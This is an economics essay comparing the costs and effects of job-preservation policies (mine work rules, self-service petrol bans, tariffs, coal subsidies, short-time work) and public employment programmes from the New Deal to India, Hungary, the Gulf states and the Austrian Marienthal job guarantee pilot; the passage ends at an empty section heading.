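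Productivity had shown little trend in the 1970s. By 1987 Minnesota's mines were producing 2.2 times as much per hour worked as in 1980, and labour productivity in the American and Canadian industries as a whole had roughly doubled. Schmitz checked the usual explanations and found that none accounted for much of the increase.

| Possible cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| The worst mines closed | Closures never explained more than 7% of Minnesota's gain |
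| Mines kept only their best deposits | Most surviving mines produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980 |
| New technology | Investment fell to record lows relative to output; the steel industry modernized much faster but gained only 63%, against 103% for American ore |
| More skilled workers | Canadian hours fell 46%, and 43% after adjusting for age and education |
| Dearer labour, so more machines | Labour costs rose more slowly relative to equipment prices than in the 1970s |
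| Buying in parts and repairs | These rose only from 9.3% to 13.6% of American spending on materials |

The work rules had kept production and repair strictly apart. A machine operator could not replace a fuse or a wiper blade, or help the repair worker who came to do it. Repair workers belonged to nearly 30 job categories and could not do tasks from any category but their own. Wirtz (2003), in *Mining for Missing Links*, traces these rules to steel industry managers around 1900, not to union demands. The managers wanted narrow jobs so that skilled mechanics would depend on them. Workers opposed the rules at first but later defended them.

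Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, changed its rules the most. Before the crisis, about 52 of every 100 workers did repairs. Afterwards, 50 workers produced as much as 100 had before, and only about 14 of the 50 did repairs. Minntac had estimated in its own study that it would need two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to maintain their machines.

Other mines fit the same pattern. One Minnesota mine reopened without a union in 1990 and was soon producing four times as much per hour as in 1980, while the rest reached at most three times their 1980 level. At Robe River in Australia, where there was no slump, new owners scrapped the work rules in 1986, and labour productivity tripled in five years.

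None of this evidence separates the effect of the rules from the effect of miners' fear that their mine would close. Frightened miners may have worked harder whatever the contract said, as Arnot suspected of the workers at Shchekino. When Wirtz asked how much of the gain came from the rules, Schmitz said "it's hard to come up with an exact number", but he thought it was a lot.

### Why the loss exceeded the wages

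A fireman with little to do cost the railroad his wage but did not slow the train. The mines' rules added to wage costs and also stopped the machines. When a truck blew a fuse, it sat until a repair worker arrived. At the end of a shift, a van took each driver back to a fixed point and then brought out the replacement, so the truck could idle for 15 to 30 minutes or more. While trucks stood idle, the furnaces that baked the pellets kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

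Suppose a mine has 100 workers and its machines run six hours of an eight-hour shift, producing 600 tons. Without the rules, it needs only 80 workers, and the machines run seven hours and produce 700 tons. Output per worker rises from 6 tons to 8.75. Cutting staff alone would have raised it only to 7.5. The mine could pay the 20 surplus workers full wages to stay at home and still produce 100 more tons per shift.

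The fuel figures support this. Between 1982 and 1987, American mines increased their output by 45% but used over 15% less vehicle fuel and only about 3% more furnace fuel. Electricity use rose slightly faster than output, as one would expect if mines had always switched off electrical machines during stoppages. Some of the fuel saving came from the recovery in output, because in 1982 the mines were heating furnaces to bake very few pellets. But Canadian data begin in 1981, before the worst of the slump there, and still show the mines getting nearly 60% more ore from the same materials at their peak.

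This makes the old rules hard to explain as a benefit for workers. Miners who wanted an easier day could have had one without idling the trucks. Schmitz suggests that workers, managers and towns may have disagreed about how to divide the savings, or not trusted one another to keep an agreement. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss 2017) offers another explanation. In its model, a union values the number of its members as well as their pay and comfort, and bargains for all three to get a share of a protected firm's profits. When competition shrinks those profits, the union gives up some of each. In Canada the price of ore fell by 51% and real wages by 7%. The model explains surplus workers and a gentle pace better than it explains rules that kept a welder and a machine idle until a pipefitter arrived.

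Schmitz does not track what happened to the miners who lost their jobs. American iron ore mines employed 18,200 people in 1980, many of them in places with little other work. In 1984 a Wall Street Journal headline called Minnesota's Iron Range a "pocket of poverty". If the miners who were let go found no other work, the country gained little from freeing up their labor. Either way, it gained from using less fuel and equipment per ton of ore.

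Mines elsewhere changed much less when their market was secure. *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2002) compared iron ore producers around the world. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but hardly at all around the Pacific. Most Atlantic producers doubled their labour productivity. Pacific producers gained little, as did Brazil, which could undercut everyone else. New technology would probably have spread to all of them, so the comparison is good evidence that the threat of closure caused the gains. It is weaker evidence about the effect of work rules, because a threatened mine may change many things at once.

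### Petrol pump attendants

Preserving a job costs much less when the job does not delay other work. Twenty-three American states had bans on drivers pumping their own petrol in 1968, but by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had them. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) estimated that the bans raised retail margins in those two states by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. The bans did little to protect small stations, which had been one of their stated purposes.

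The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis reached a similar figure in *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) by comparing Oregon with neighbouring Washington. It calculated that Oregon's stations employed about 2,400 more people than they would have at Washington's rate, and that the ban on self-service cost drivers at most 3 to 5 cents a gallon. Oregonians bought roughly 1.5 billion gallons a year, so each extra job cost them at most $19,000 to $31,000 a year. The lower figure is close to a year's full-time pay at Oregon's minimum wage at the time, so drivers were mostly paying for the attendants' time.

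A later change in the law allowed a better test: in 2018 Oregon let stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people offer self-service. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, compared prices in those counties with prices in larger ones. Prices in the smaller counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, according to Melo's summary of the research for the Cato Institute, *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*. That would save a household with three drivers about $90 a year. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, had argued that the bans were socially and economically beneficial and did not raise prices, but Melo's result casts doubt on the claim about prices.

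Drivers also get a service for their money, since an attendant pumps the fuel for them. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) found in *Customer-Employee Substitution* that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, noting that customers had taken over the work. Conventional statistics count this as a rise in productivity because they leave out the customer's labour. Part of the gain is real, since attendants often wait for cars, while drivers have to be at the station anyway.

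The attendants may not have needed the protection. Oregon employers had 200 vacancies for attendants in 2017 and 596 in 2022, and they described 93% of the 2022 vacancies as hard to fill, according to Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024). Oregon legalized self-service statewide in 2023, but OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023) reports that stations in populous counties still had to staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them. New Jersey still bans self-service and has about 7,000 attendants, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

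### Jobs saved by tariffs

Tariffs are a far more expensive way to keep people in work. In 2018 the United States put a tariff on washing machines from nearly every country. In *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of U.S. Trade Policy*, Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2019) compared washing machine prices with those of other appliances and found that washing machine prices rose by nearly 12%. The price of tumble dryers, which the tariff did not cover, rose by a similar amount because people buy the two together. Consumers paid about $1.5 billion more a year, and the government collected $82 million in tariffs. The policy reportedly created about 1,800 jobs. After subtracting the tariff revenue, each job cost consumers more than $815,000 a year.

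The cost is so high because American manufacturers raised their prices too, so customers paid extra for nearly every machine, including those that American workers would have made without the tariff.

Estimates for steel are similar. Hufbauer and Jung, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Steel Tariffs an Utterly Unsurprising Cost Benefit Calculation* (2019), calculated that the 2018 steel tariffs would create 8,700 jobs. For each job, they estimated, steel users would pay an extra $650,000 and steel firms would earn an extra $270,000 in profit. The job gains may have been smaller. PBS's *Why Trump tariffs haven't revitalized American steelmakers* reported that the industry had added only 1,800 jobs since the month before the tariffs began, though it might have lost jobs without them.

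These figures measure what customers paid, which is more than the country lost, because the steel firms' extra profit went to their owners and the tariff revenue went to the government. Baker, an American economist, objects that some of the $815,000 may also have gone to higher pay for people already making washing machines, and that the calculation leaves out effects on the wider economy. Those effects could make the country's loss larger or smaller. For instance, Durante (2024) points out in *How the Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Harmed the Economy* that higher steel prices eliminate jobs at firms that use steel. Even if the country lost only a tenth of what consumers paid, each washing machine job would have cost it about $80,000 a year.

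### Running down coal slowly or fast

Germany spent six decades closing its hard coal mines. They employed about 600,000 people in 1957, when customers were beginning to switch to oil and cheaper imported coal. Governments subsidized the mines' sales and cut the workforce through attrition, transfers and early retirement. A 2007 settlement set 2018 as the final date and ruled out compulsory redundancies. Underground miners could leave at 50 with state support until their pensions began. The last mine closed in December 2018.

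In the mid-2000s the subsidies were about €2.5 billion a year for fewer than 40,000 miners, or more than €60,000 per job. Some of this paid for closures and old liabilities, but the rest probably still exceeded a typical miner's pay, so the government could have imported the coal, paid the miners their wages to stay at home and saved money. As in the iron ore mines, wages were only part of the cost, because German mines also used machinery, steel and electricity to dig coal that cost more than twice as much as imports.

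Britain closed its mines much faster. The industry had about 200,000 workers when a year-long strike against closures began in 1984, and fewer than 20,000 a decade later. Long-serving miners received lump sums that could reach tens of thousands of pounds. The economist Andrew Glyn argued on the miners' behalf that closing loss-making pits would cost the government more than it saved, because the government would lose the miners' taxes and have to pay them benefits.

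Glyn's argument depended on the miners not finding other work, and many did not. Large numbers of men left the labour force and so never appeared in the unemployment figures. The government continued to support them, often through sickness benefits, after it stopped supporting the pits.

German miners were spared most of this, but when the last mine closed, unemployment in the Ruhr, the centre of German coal mining, was still nearly twice the national average. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, because steel had also declined in the Ruhr, and the Ruhr is a dense urban area while many British pits stood beside isolated villages. Still, slow closure seems to have protected miners much better than it created jobs for their children. It also cost far more than necessary, since Germany could have given miners similar security by retiring them earlier and digging less coal.

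### Short-time work

The best case for preserving jobs comes from short-time work, in which a government pays firms to cut hours instead of staff. Under the German version, *Kurzarbeit*, workers without children normally receive 60% of the net pay they lose.

Suppose orders at a firm fall by 30% and it cuts the hours of all 100 workers by the same proportion. Each worker used to take home €2,000 a month and now gets €1,400 from the firm and €360 from the state, a loss of 12%. The state pays €36,000 a month for all 100. If the firm had dismissed 30 workers instead, each would have received €1,200 a month in unemployment benefit, which also comes to €36,000. Short-time work therefore costs the state no more at first, and it spreads the loss across 100 households.

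The firm also keeps people who know its machines and customers. When orders recover, it can increase their hours the next day without recruiting or training anyone. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5% while unemployment barely rose, with over 1.4 million people on short-time work at the peak. Firms also let workers take time off they had earned through overtime, so short-time work was only part of the reason.

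The cost of saving a job this way depends on which firms get the money. In the example, the state breaks even only if the firm would otherwise have dismissed all 30 people. If it would have dismissed only ten, the state pays out €36,000 a month but saves €12,000 in unemployment benefit, so each job saved costs a net €2,400 a month, more than the worker used to take home.

The American Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 wasted money on a huge scale by offering forgivable loans to almost any small firm, including many that would have kept their staff without them. Limiting support to firms whose orders have collapsed reduces the waste, because those firms are the most likely to lay people off.

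Short-time work helps much less when demand does not return. If orders at the German firm were still down after a year, the state would have spent €432,000 and the firm would still have 30 more workers than it needed. If the firm had dismissed them at the start, some would have found new jobs, and the state would have stopped paying them.

The subsidy can also hold back growing firms nearby that could have hired those workers. East Germany in 1991 was an extreme case, because many factories with workers on short time had no future.

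Officials often cannot tell at the start whether a slump will pass, and a firm usually knows more about its own prospects than they do. Germany normally makes firms pay the social insurance contributions on the hours their staff do not work, so keeping people with no prospect of work costs the firm money. The government refunded much of this in 2009 and 2020, which helped more firms keep their staff through those slumps but also made it cheaper to keep workers whose jobs were not coming back.

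## Evaluations of large public employment programmes

A government that creates new jobs, rather than preserving old ones, can choose work that somebody needs. It can also decide who gets the jobs and whether people may refuse them. The largest programmes made these choices very differently.

| Programme | Size | Cost | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration, US, 1935–43 | 3.3 million people at its peak | About $11 billion in total | Usually one person per needy household |
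| Civilian Conservation Corps, US, 1933–42 | 3 million people in total | $1,004 per person per year, or $18,000 in 2022 money | Poor, unmarried, unemployed men, mostly aged 17 to 25 |
| CETA public service jobs, US, 1974–81 | About 750,000 people at the peak | About $6 billion in 1978 | Unemployed people, later mainly the poor and long-term unemployed |
| Rural employment guarantee, India, 2006–26 | About 50 million households in a typical year | Up to about 0.6% of GDP a year | Any rural household, for up to 100 days a year |
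| Public works, Hungary, from 2011 | About 220,000 people in 2016 | About 0.8% of GDP a year | Registered unemployed people, who could lose benefits if they refused |
| Government jobs in the Gulf states | Over 60% of the national labour force in most states in 2001 | Wage bill above 10% of GDP in most states | Citizens, through an unwritten guarantee |

### The New Deal

The Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed about 8.5 million Americans over eight years. Most of them built roads, schools, parks and other public works, though some wrote guidebooks or put on plays. The WPA paid more than relief benefits but usually less than a full-time private job, so that people would leave when they found other work.

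The standard estimates of US unemployment in the 1930s counted people in work-relief jobs as unemployed. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby counted them as employed instead, which lowered the estimated unemployment rate for 1936 from about 17% to about 10%.

Most evaluations of the WPA compare places that got more relief work with places that got less. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor found in monthly data for large American cities that private employment fell and private earnings rose after relief work expanded. This fits employers' complaints at the time that relief work made it harder to hire. Fishback's 2017 survey of research on the New Deal as a whole reported lower crime and fewer deaths, but usually no gain in employment. Such comparisons are difficult because the government sent more money to harder-hit places. They also leave out the value of the roads and schools it built, many of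 which Americans still use.

The evidence about individuals is better for the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC), which sent young men to rural camps of about 200 to plant trees, build parks and repair land damaged by the Dust Bowl. They earned $30 a month, of which $25 went to their families. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) matched the records of about 25,000 men from Colorado and New Mexico to census, army, social security and death records. It lacked a suitable comparison group of men who had never joined, so it compared men who stayed for longer and shorter periods.

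An extra year in the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) had no clear effect on a man's employment or earnings in 1940, but it raised his lifetime earnings by 5.2% and added about a year to his life. It also made him about an inch taller, gave him slightly more schooling and made him 10% less likely to claim disability benefits later. The survival gain appeared only after age 55, so an evaluation with the usual short follow-up would have missed it.

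Men who stayed longer might already have been healthier or more disciplined when they joined. But many left for arbitrary reasons, such as the government closing their camp, and adjusting for the men's backgrounds changed the results little. Aizer and colleagues also used a randomized trial of Job Corps, a modern programme modelled on the CCC, to estimate how men who stayed differed from those who left, and accounting for those differences changed the results little too. However, men who stayed longer had somewhat more schooling before they joined, so some bias may remain.

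Aizer and colleagues estimate that participants gained $6 for every dollar of net public cost. The gain falls to $2.50 without the value of longer lives, which they put at $150,000 per added year, and to less than $1 if only the short-term effects count. Their calculation treats all of a man's pay and board as a gain, although some men would have earned something elsewhere, but it leaves out the value of the trees and parks.

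It is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the work. Many of the men arrived underfed, and the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) camps gave them regular meals, vaccinations, dental care and classes. Food probably explains much of the extra height. A programme that provided the same services without the work might have had similar effects, but none existed for comparison. The CCC probably made up for only part of the damage the Depression did to these men's incomes and health.

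### CETA and the missing extra jobs

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) gave American local governments federal money to hire unemployed people. This created a risk of crowding-out, because a city short of money could use the grant to pay firefighters it would otherwise have paid itself.

Economists disagreed about how often this crowding-out happened. George Johnson and James Tomola estimated in 1977 that there was little at first, but that after about a year and a half it cancelled out all the new jobs. Michael Borus and Daniel Hamermesh then showed that small changes in the statistical method produced very different estimates. A team led by Richard Nathan instead had local observers assess what several dozen governments would have done without the money. They put crowding-out at about one job in five. The observers knew the local budgets well, but they relied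 partly on officials who had reason to say the jobs were new.

The disagreement greatly affects the estimated cost of each additional job. If a CETA job cost $10,000 a year and one in five replaced a job that the city would have funded anyway, each additional job cost $12,500. If four in five did, each additional job cost $50,000.

In 1978 Congress limited wages and how long people could stay in the jobs, and directed more of the jobs to poor people who had been out of work for months. This made crowding-out harder, because cities could no longer use the money to hire the experienced workers they would have hired anyway. It probably also made the work less useful to the cities. Any job guarantee faces the same trade-off, because the most useful jobs are the ones a town is most likely to have funded already.

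Women who had held CETA jobs generally earned more afterwards, while men gained little or nothing. Estimates of the gains varied widely, mainly because researchers chose different comparison groups. Newspapers reported fraud and patronage in the programme, and the government ended the public jobs in 1981.

### What happened after the job ended

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for unemployed people, including training, job-search help, public jobs and subsidies for private employers. Each study had to use data on individuals and either compare participants with a control group or correct statistically for who took part.

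Across all types, the programmes typically raised participants' employment by 1 to 3 percentage points in the year after they ended, and by 5 to 12 points after more than two years. Public job programmes did worst, with "small or even negative" average effects however long researchers followed the participants.

One likely reason is that people with a public job have less time and less need to look for another. Private employers may also see little value in the experience, or assume that people on the programme could not get hired elsewhere. Training does better over time because people can keep using the skills.

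Kasy and Lehner suggest crowding-out as another reason. This explanation is less convincing, because most of these studies compare participants with similar people outside the programme. If public jobs reduced private hiring in the area, both groups would lose work, and the gap between them might not change.

The estimates also leave out the public job itself, because they start when it ends. Suppose 100 unemployed people get public jobs for a year, and a year later 40 of them have ordinary jobs, the same number as in the comparison group. The programme would score zero even though it had provided 100 person-years of work. Kasy and Lehner argue that public employment should be judged by its effects on people's welfare, including their dignity and social inclusion, not only by their later earnings.

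This argument supports a permanent guarantee well for people whom private employers are unlikely to hire, but it does little to justify a temporary scheme that the government promoted as a route into ordinary work. It also means that the cost recurs for as long as people need the jobs, so it is natural to compare such a guarantee with simply giving people cash.

We can also learn little about voluntary guarantees from the pooled results. About half of the studies came from Nordic and German-speaking countries, and relatively few of the estimates concerned public jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the estimates covered people on unemployment insurance, who typically had to take part in a programme to keep their benefits. The longest follow-ups were also short compared with the follow-up of the CCC, which would have looked like a failure after three years. Across all types of programme, effects were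 larger for the long-term unemployed and during recessions.

### India's rural guarantee

India's rural employment guarantee set no limit on how many years people could take part. They could do a few weeks of public work each year and return to farm labour in between. The programme promised households 100 days of work a year, but participating households averaged between 38 and 52 days from 2008–09 onwards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026). Some households wanted fewer than 100 days, but surveys found that many wanted more than they got.

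The government introduced the scheme in poorer districts first. Clément Imbert and John Papp (2015) compared these districts with those that got it later. In the dry season, when most of the public works took place, wages for casual labour rose by almost 5% in the early districts. Private work fell by roughly as much as public work rose.

There was crowding-out, but poor people still gained. Labourers who never joined the scheme earned more per day worked, and the gains to the poor from higher wages were large compared with what participants gained directly. The farmers who hired labour paid these higher wages.

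Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sukhtankar Sandip (2023) studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh that used biometric cards to pay workers in a public employment scheme faster and make it harder for officials to steal their wages. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts, home to around 20 million people. In places that got the cards early, earnings rose by 14% among the households the scheme served, and poverty fell by 26%. About 86% of the extra income came from outside the scheme, because private employers paid more and hired more people.

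Employers hired more people when wages went up, which may seem odd. Suppose a landowner is the only employer in a village and pays ten labourers 100 rupees a day. An eleventh would come only for 110, and the landowner would then have to pay everyone 110. The daily wage bill would rise from 1,000 to 1,210 rupees, so the extra labourer would cost 210. If that labourer's work is worth only 150, the landowner won't hire an eleventh.

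If the public scheme reliably offers everyone 110 rupees, the landowner has to match this just to keep the first ten labourers. Hiring the eleventh then costs only 110 rupees more, so it becomes worthwhile. The Andhra Pradesh results fit this explanation, because employment rose more where fewer people owned the land.

Kasy and Lehner cite both studies as evidence of positive effects on wages and employment, but only the later one found that private employment rose. The later result is more reliable because the study was randomized, though it comes from a single state that ran the scheme better than most. Imbert and Papp studied the scheme's introduction, whereas the later study measured what happened when an existing scheme started to pay people properly.

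### Would cash have reduced poverty more?

A day of public work costs more than the wage. Suppose the government spends 150 rupees on it, 100 on the wage and 50 on materials and supervision. If officials steal 10 rupees of the wage and the worker gives up 30 rupees of other earnings, the worker gains 60. If the government instead divided the 150 rupees equally among everyone in a village where half the people are poor, the poor would get 75. The work scheme would help the poor more only if what it built was worth more than 15 rupees to them.

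Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2016) compared the scheme with cash payments, using survey data from Bihar, one of India's poorest states. They found that the same budget would have reduced poverty more if it had been divided equally among everyone or paid to households with ration cards for the poor. Public works would reduce poverty more than cash only if they created assets that were valuable to poor people.

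The scheme did badly in Bihar partly because officials ran it badly. Related research estimated that it could have cut the poverty rate by at least 14 percentage points if everyone who wanted work had got it at the full wage, but the actual reduction was about one point.

Cash payments might not have helped people more than the job guarantee did in Andhra Pradesh, where most of the benefit came through private wages and jobs. An equal payment to everyone could also raise wages by letting people refuse bad offers, but it would not set a particular wage for landowners to match. A job guarantee only raises private wages in this way if people believe they can get the work, and many people in Bihar could not get it.

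### What replaced the Indian scheme

In December 2025, Parliament passed a replacement for MGNREGA called VB-G RAM G. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year. According to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, it also pauses work for 60 days during the main sowing and harvesting seasons to keep workers available for farms. The pause limits crowding-out, but it also weakens labourers' bargaining position when farmers need them most.

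The change in funding may matter more than the extra days. The national government used to pay all the wages and provide more money when more people asked for work. Most states must now pay 40% of the cost. Each state also gets a set allocation instead of funding based on demand, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. A state that spends more than its allocation must cover the difference. *VB G RAM G* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the states' combined bill will rise about fourfold, to 353 billion rupees.

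A poor state in a drought would have the most people asking for work and the least money to pay them. The chair of a parliamentary committee warned that some states might not fully take part, and wanted the old and new schemes to overlap for six months, according to Outlook India's *VB-G RAMG To Replace MGNREGA From July 1*.

The early figures are not encouraging. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Employment generation slowed under VB-G Ram G* (2026) reported far fewer days of work than a year earlier, in what is usually the busiest season. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) reported that by late October the government had counted 317 million days of work for about 22 million households, an average of about 14 days each. The government called the transition seamless. Some of the slowdown may come from the changeover and could be temporary.

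### Hungary: public work as a condition

Hungary's government expanded public works in 2011 and cut unemployment insurance to three months. When the insurance ran out, an unemployed person could get a small monthly benefit or a public job that paid about 70% of the minimum wage, which was more than twice the benefit. Anyone who refused a public job could lose the benefit. Public workers mostly cleared ditches, swept streets and grew vegetables for their local councils.

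The programme made unemployment look much lower, because the official statistics counted participants as employed. The unemployment rate fell from about 11% in 2012 to about 5% in 2016. If everyone in public works had been counted as unemployed, as WPA workers were in the 1930s, the 2016 rate would have been close to 10%.

In the mid-2010s, only 10% to 20% of participants had a regular job six months after leaving. Many lived in villages with hardly any private employers, so they would have struggled to find work anyway. But Hungarian researchers who compared participants with similar jobseekers generally found that public work lowered participants' chances of getting a regular job.

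When private employers ran short of workers later in the decade, the number of people in public works fell by more than half. The government had also cut places and restricted entry, so not everyone who left went to a better job. Still, the decline suggests that a lack of job offers had kept many participants out of private work more than an inability to do it.

In Hungary, local mayors often decided who got public work, which gave them power over poor villagers with no other income. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young documented cases in which local officials used access to these jobs to influence how people voted. Hungary required people to accept public work but gave them no right to demand it. A guaranteed right to a job would reduce the mayors' power, because they could not threaten to withhold it.

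### The Gulf states

The oil-rich Gulf monarchies went furthest in providing public jobs, and offered far better ones. Fasano and Goyal, in *Emerging Strains in GCC Labor Markets*, describe governments that acted as "employers of first and last resort" for their citizens. Government jobs offered high pay, security, generous pensions and hours short enough for some civil servants to run a business on the side. In every Gulf monarchy except Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, the public sector employed about 60% or more of the citizens in the workforce.

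Many of these people did necessary work as teachers, nurses and police officers, so government employment in the Gulf was not all make-work. But governments also hired citizens to share out oil money, which made the jobs partly a cash transfer.

Foreigners held more than 85% of private jobs outside the oil industry, and employers found them cheaper, better trained and easier to dismiss than citizens. Private firms were reluctant to train citizens, who might leave for government jobs at any time. In the United Arab Emirates, average private wages fell by almost 8% between 1997 and 2001, while wages in government services rose by 11%.

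Government jobs also raised citizens' reservation wages, the lowest pay for which they would take a job. Suppose a new graduate can earn $1,500 a month at a private firm now or wait two years for a government job at $3,000. Over ten years, the graduate would earn $180,000 at the private firm and $288,000 by waiting. If taking the private job would mean losing a place in the queue, it makes sense to stay unemployed, especially if the graduate's parents can help.

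The guarantee of a government job also affected what people studied, because they expected to be hired whatever their subject. Fasano and Goyal cite figures showing that 38% of Gulf graduates studied social or Islamic subjects, compared with 18% in technical fields and 11% in business. Public hiring therefore left many citizens less prepared for private work, which made it harder for governments to stop hiring them.

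*Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?* (Behar and Mok, 2013) compared many rich and developing countries. Its results point to full crowding-out, with each additional public job matched by one fewer private job and no reduction in unemployment. But governments may hire more people where private firms offer little work, which would produce the same pattern without crowding-out. The result is therefore only suggestive, though it fits what happened in the Gulf.

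Oman shows that the pattern can change. *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman* (Tabti and Troug, 2025) reports that 56% of working Omanis now have private jobs. Between 2013 and 2019, the number of Omanis in private jobs grew by 44%, compared with 12% in the public sector. But the private figure includes jobs at some state-owned companies, and quotas require firms to hire citizens. Omanis still earn about twice as much as foreigners in similar private jobs, partly because private employers must compete with government pay.

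*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. But the government jobs paid well and demanded little, so this doesn't show that a guaranteed low-wage job would make people equally happy. Chan and colleagues also warn that citizens became dependent on the state, which caused trouble when oil prices fell in 2014 and governments had less money to share.

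In Kuwait, 335,000 citizens worked in the public sector in 2018 and only 64,000 in the private sector, according to *Reforming the Gulf rentier state* by Steffen Hertog, a political scientist who studies the Gulf. In *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait* (2020), Hertog argues that energy subsidies and mass public employment waste money, distort the economy and mainly benefit richer households. He has proposed giving citizens cash instead. The government could end the energy subsidies and pay each adult a monthly grant of $200 if they worked for the state and $700 if they did not, according to estimates reported by Arab Times, a Kuwaiti newspaper.

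A Kuwaiti who left a government job would then receive an extra $500 a month, so a private employer could pay $500 less than the government and still match its offer. People who value the security and short hours of government work might want more than $500 to leave. The grant would at least let them take a private job without giving up their whole share of the oil money.

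## Trials and pilots of guaranteed jobs

Governments usually choose who gets a public job, so it is hard to know how the participants would have done without one. In an Austrian job guarantee pilot called MAGMA, researchers instead chose at random which of the long-term unemployed would start first. The employment service of Lower Austria ran the pilot in Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna, from October 2020 to March 2024 on a budget of €7.4 million. The town includes Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment in the early 1930s after the local factory closed.

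### The jobs in Marienthal

Residents could join after nine months out of work, later raised to twelve, according to Lehner (2025). During the pilot, 112 people qualified. The first 62 were about 45 years old on average and had spent roughly four and a half of the previous ten years registered as unemployed. Nearly a third had a recorded health condition.

Participants had about eight weeks of training and counselling, and then staff helped them look for work. If a private employer hired them, the employment service paid all their labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Those who found no work could join a new social enterprise that worked mainly for the municipality. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed for their occupation, around €1,500 a month. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) reports that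 80 people found jobs: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 in subsidized jobs elsewhere and 13 in ordinary jobs.

Staff fitted the jobs to the participants, giving shorter hours to those with children and lighter tasks to those in poor health. The enterprise employed carpenters, tailors and gardeners, and participants could propose their own projects, such as a furniture restoration workshop. A 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent out more than 600 applications in three years, took a job documenting Marienthal's history. A former canteen worker interned in a funeral parlour's office, where the owner noticed that she could paint and hired her to decorate urns as well.

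Everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it, although they could have refused without losing benefits. But the training was compulsory for people on benefits, and 32 of the 112 eligible people had not found a job.

### What changed for participants and the town

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 people into pairs of similar age, education, health and work history. They then picked one person from each pair by lottery to start work in December 2020, while the other waited until April 2021. They surveyed both groups in February 2021.

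The early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.73 against 0.58. They also felt more active and more recognized by other people, and they worried less about money. Their scores for time structure, social contact and shared purpose were higher too, but these differences were small enough that chance could explain them.

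Physical health, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. Kasy and Lehner had not expected a few months of work to affect physical health, so they take the lack of change there as a sign that people were not just giving the interviewers cheerful answers. That is reasonable, but only 42 people answered the health questions. The estimated effect on physical health was a gain of 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so the survey could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

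Kasy and Lehner looked for crowding-out by comparing the whole town with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other towns in Lower Austria whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. They published the weights before the pilot began, so they could not later choose a comparison that made the pilot look better.

Relative to the synthetic town, long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population. None of the 25 similar towns checked had as large a fall. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point.

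If every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%, or by about 60 people. Kasy and Lehner calculate that they would have detected a rise that large, and they found no systematic increase. Complete crowding-out is therefore unlikely, but partial crowding-out remains possible. Several of the 25 towns had equally large falls in total unemployment without a job guarantee, so the one-point fall could be due to chance. The figures would also not include a carpenter in the next town who lost a contract to the social enterprise.

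The late starters soon had jobs as well, so the lottery could measure only short-term effects. For the longer term, Kasy and Lehner followed 71 similar unemployed people in three of the towns that made up the synthetic control. Over three and a half years, the people in Gramatneusiedl were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 in the other towns.

| Average days per person | Gramatneusiedl | Other towns |
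|---|---|---|
| Subsidized jobs | 556 | 38 |
| Ordinary jobs | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Out of the labour force | 201 | 314 |

Subsidized jobs account for 518 of the extra days. Days worked in ordinary jobs rose by 17%, but that is only 29 days. The pilot therefore raised employment mostly by providing subsidized jobs and did little to move people into ordinary ones. Still, public job programmes have often made participants less likely to find regular work, so even a small increase compares well.

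Most of the gains in wellbeing remained in February 2022. By then participants also rated their own social status higher than people in the other towns rated theirs. This survey evidence is weaker than the employment figures, which come from official records. Only 30% of the people approached in the other towns answered the 2022 survey, against 77% in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered may have been unusual in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

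Kasy and Lehner found no evidence that the guarantee, which starts after nine months, tempted people to stop looking for work and wait for it. Unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns in every month before they became eligible, though this could be luck in such a small town.

### From zero net cost to about €220 a month

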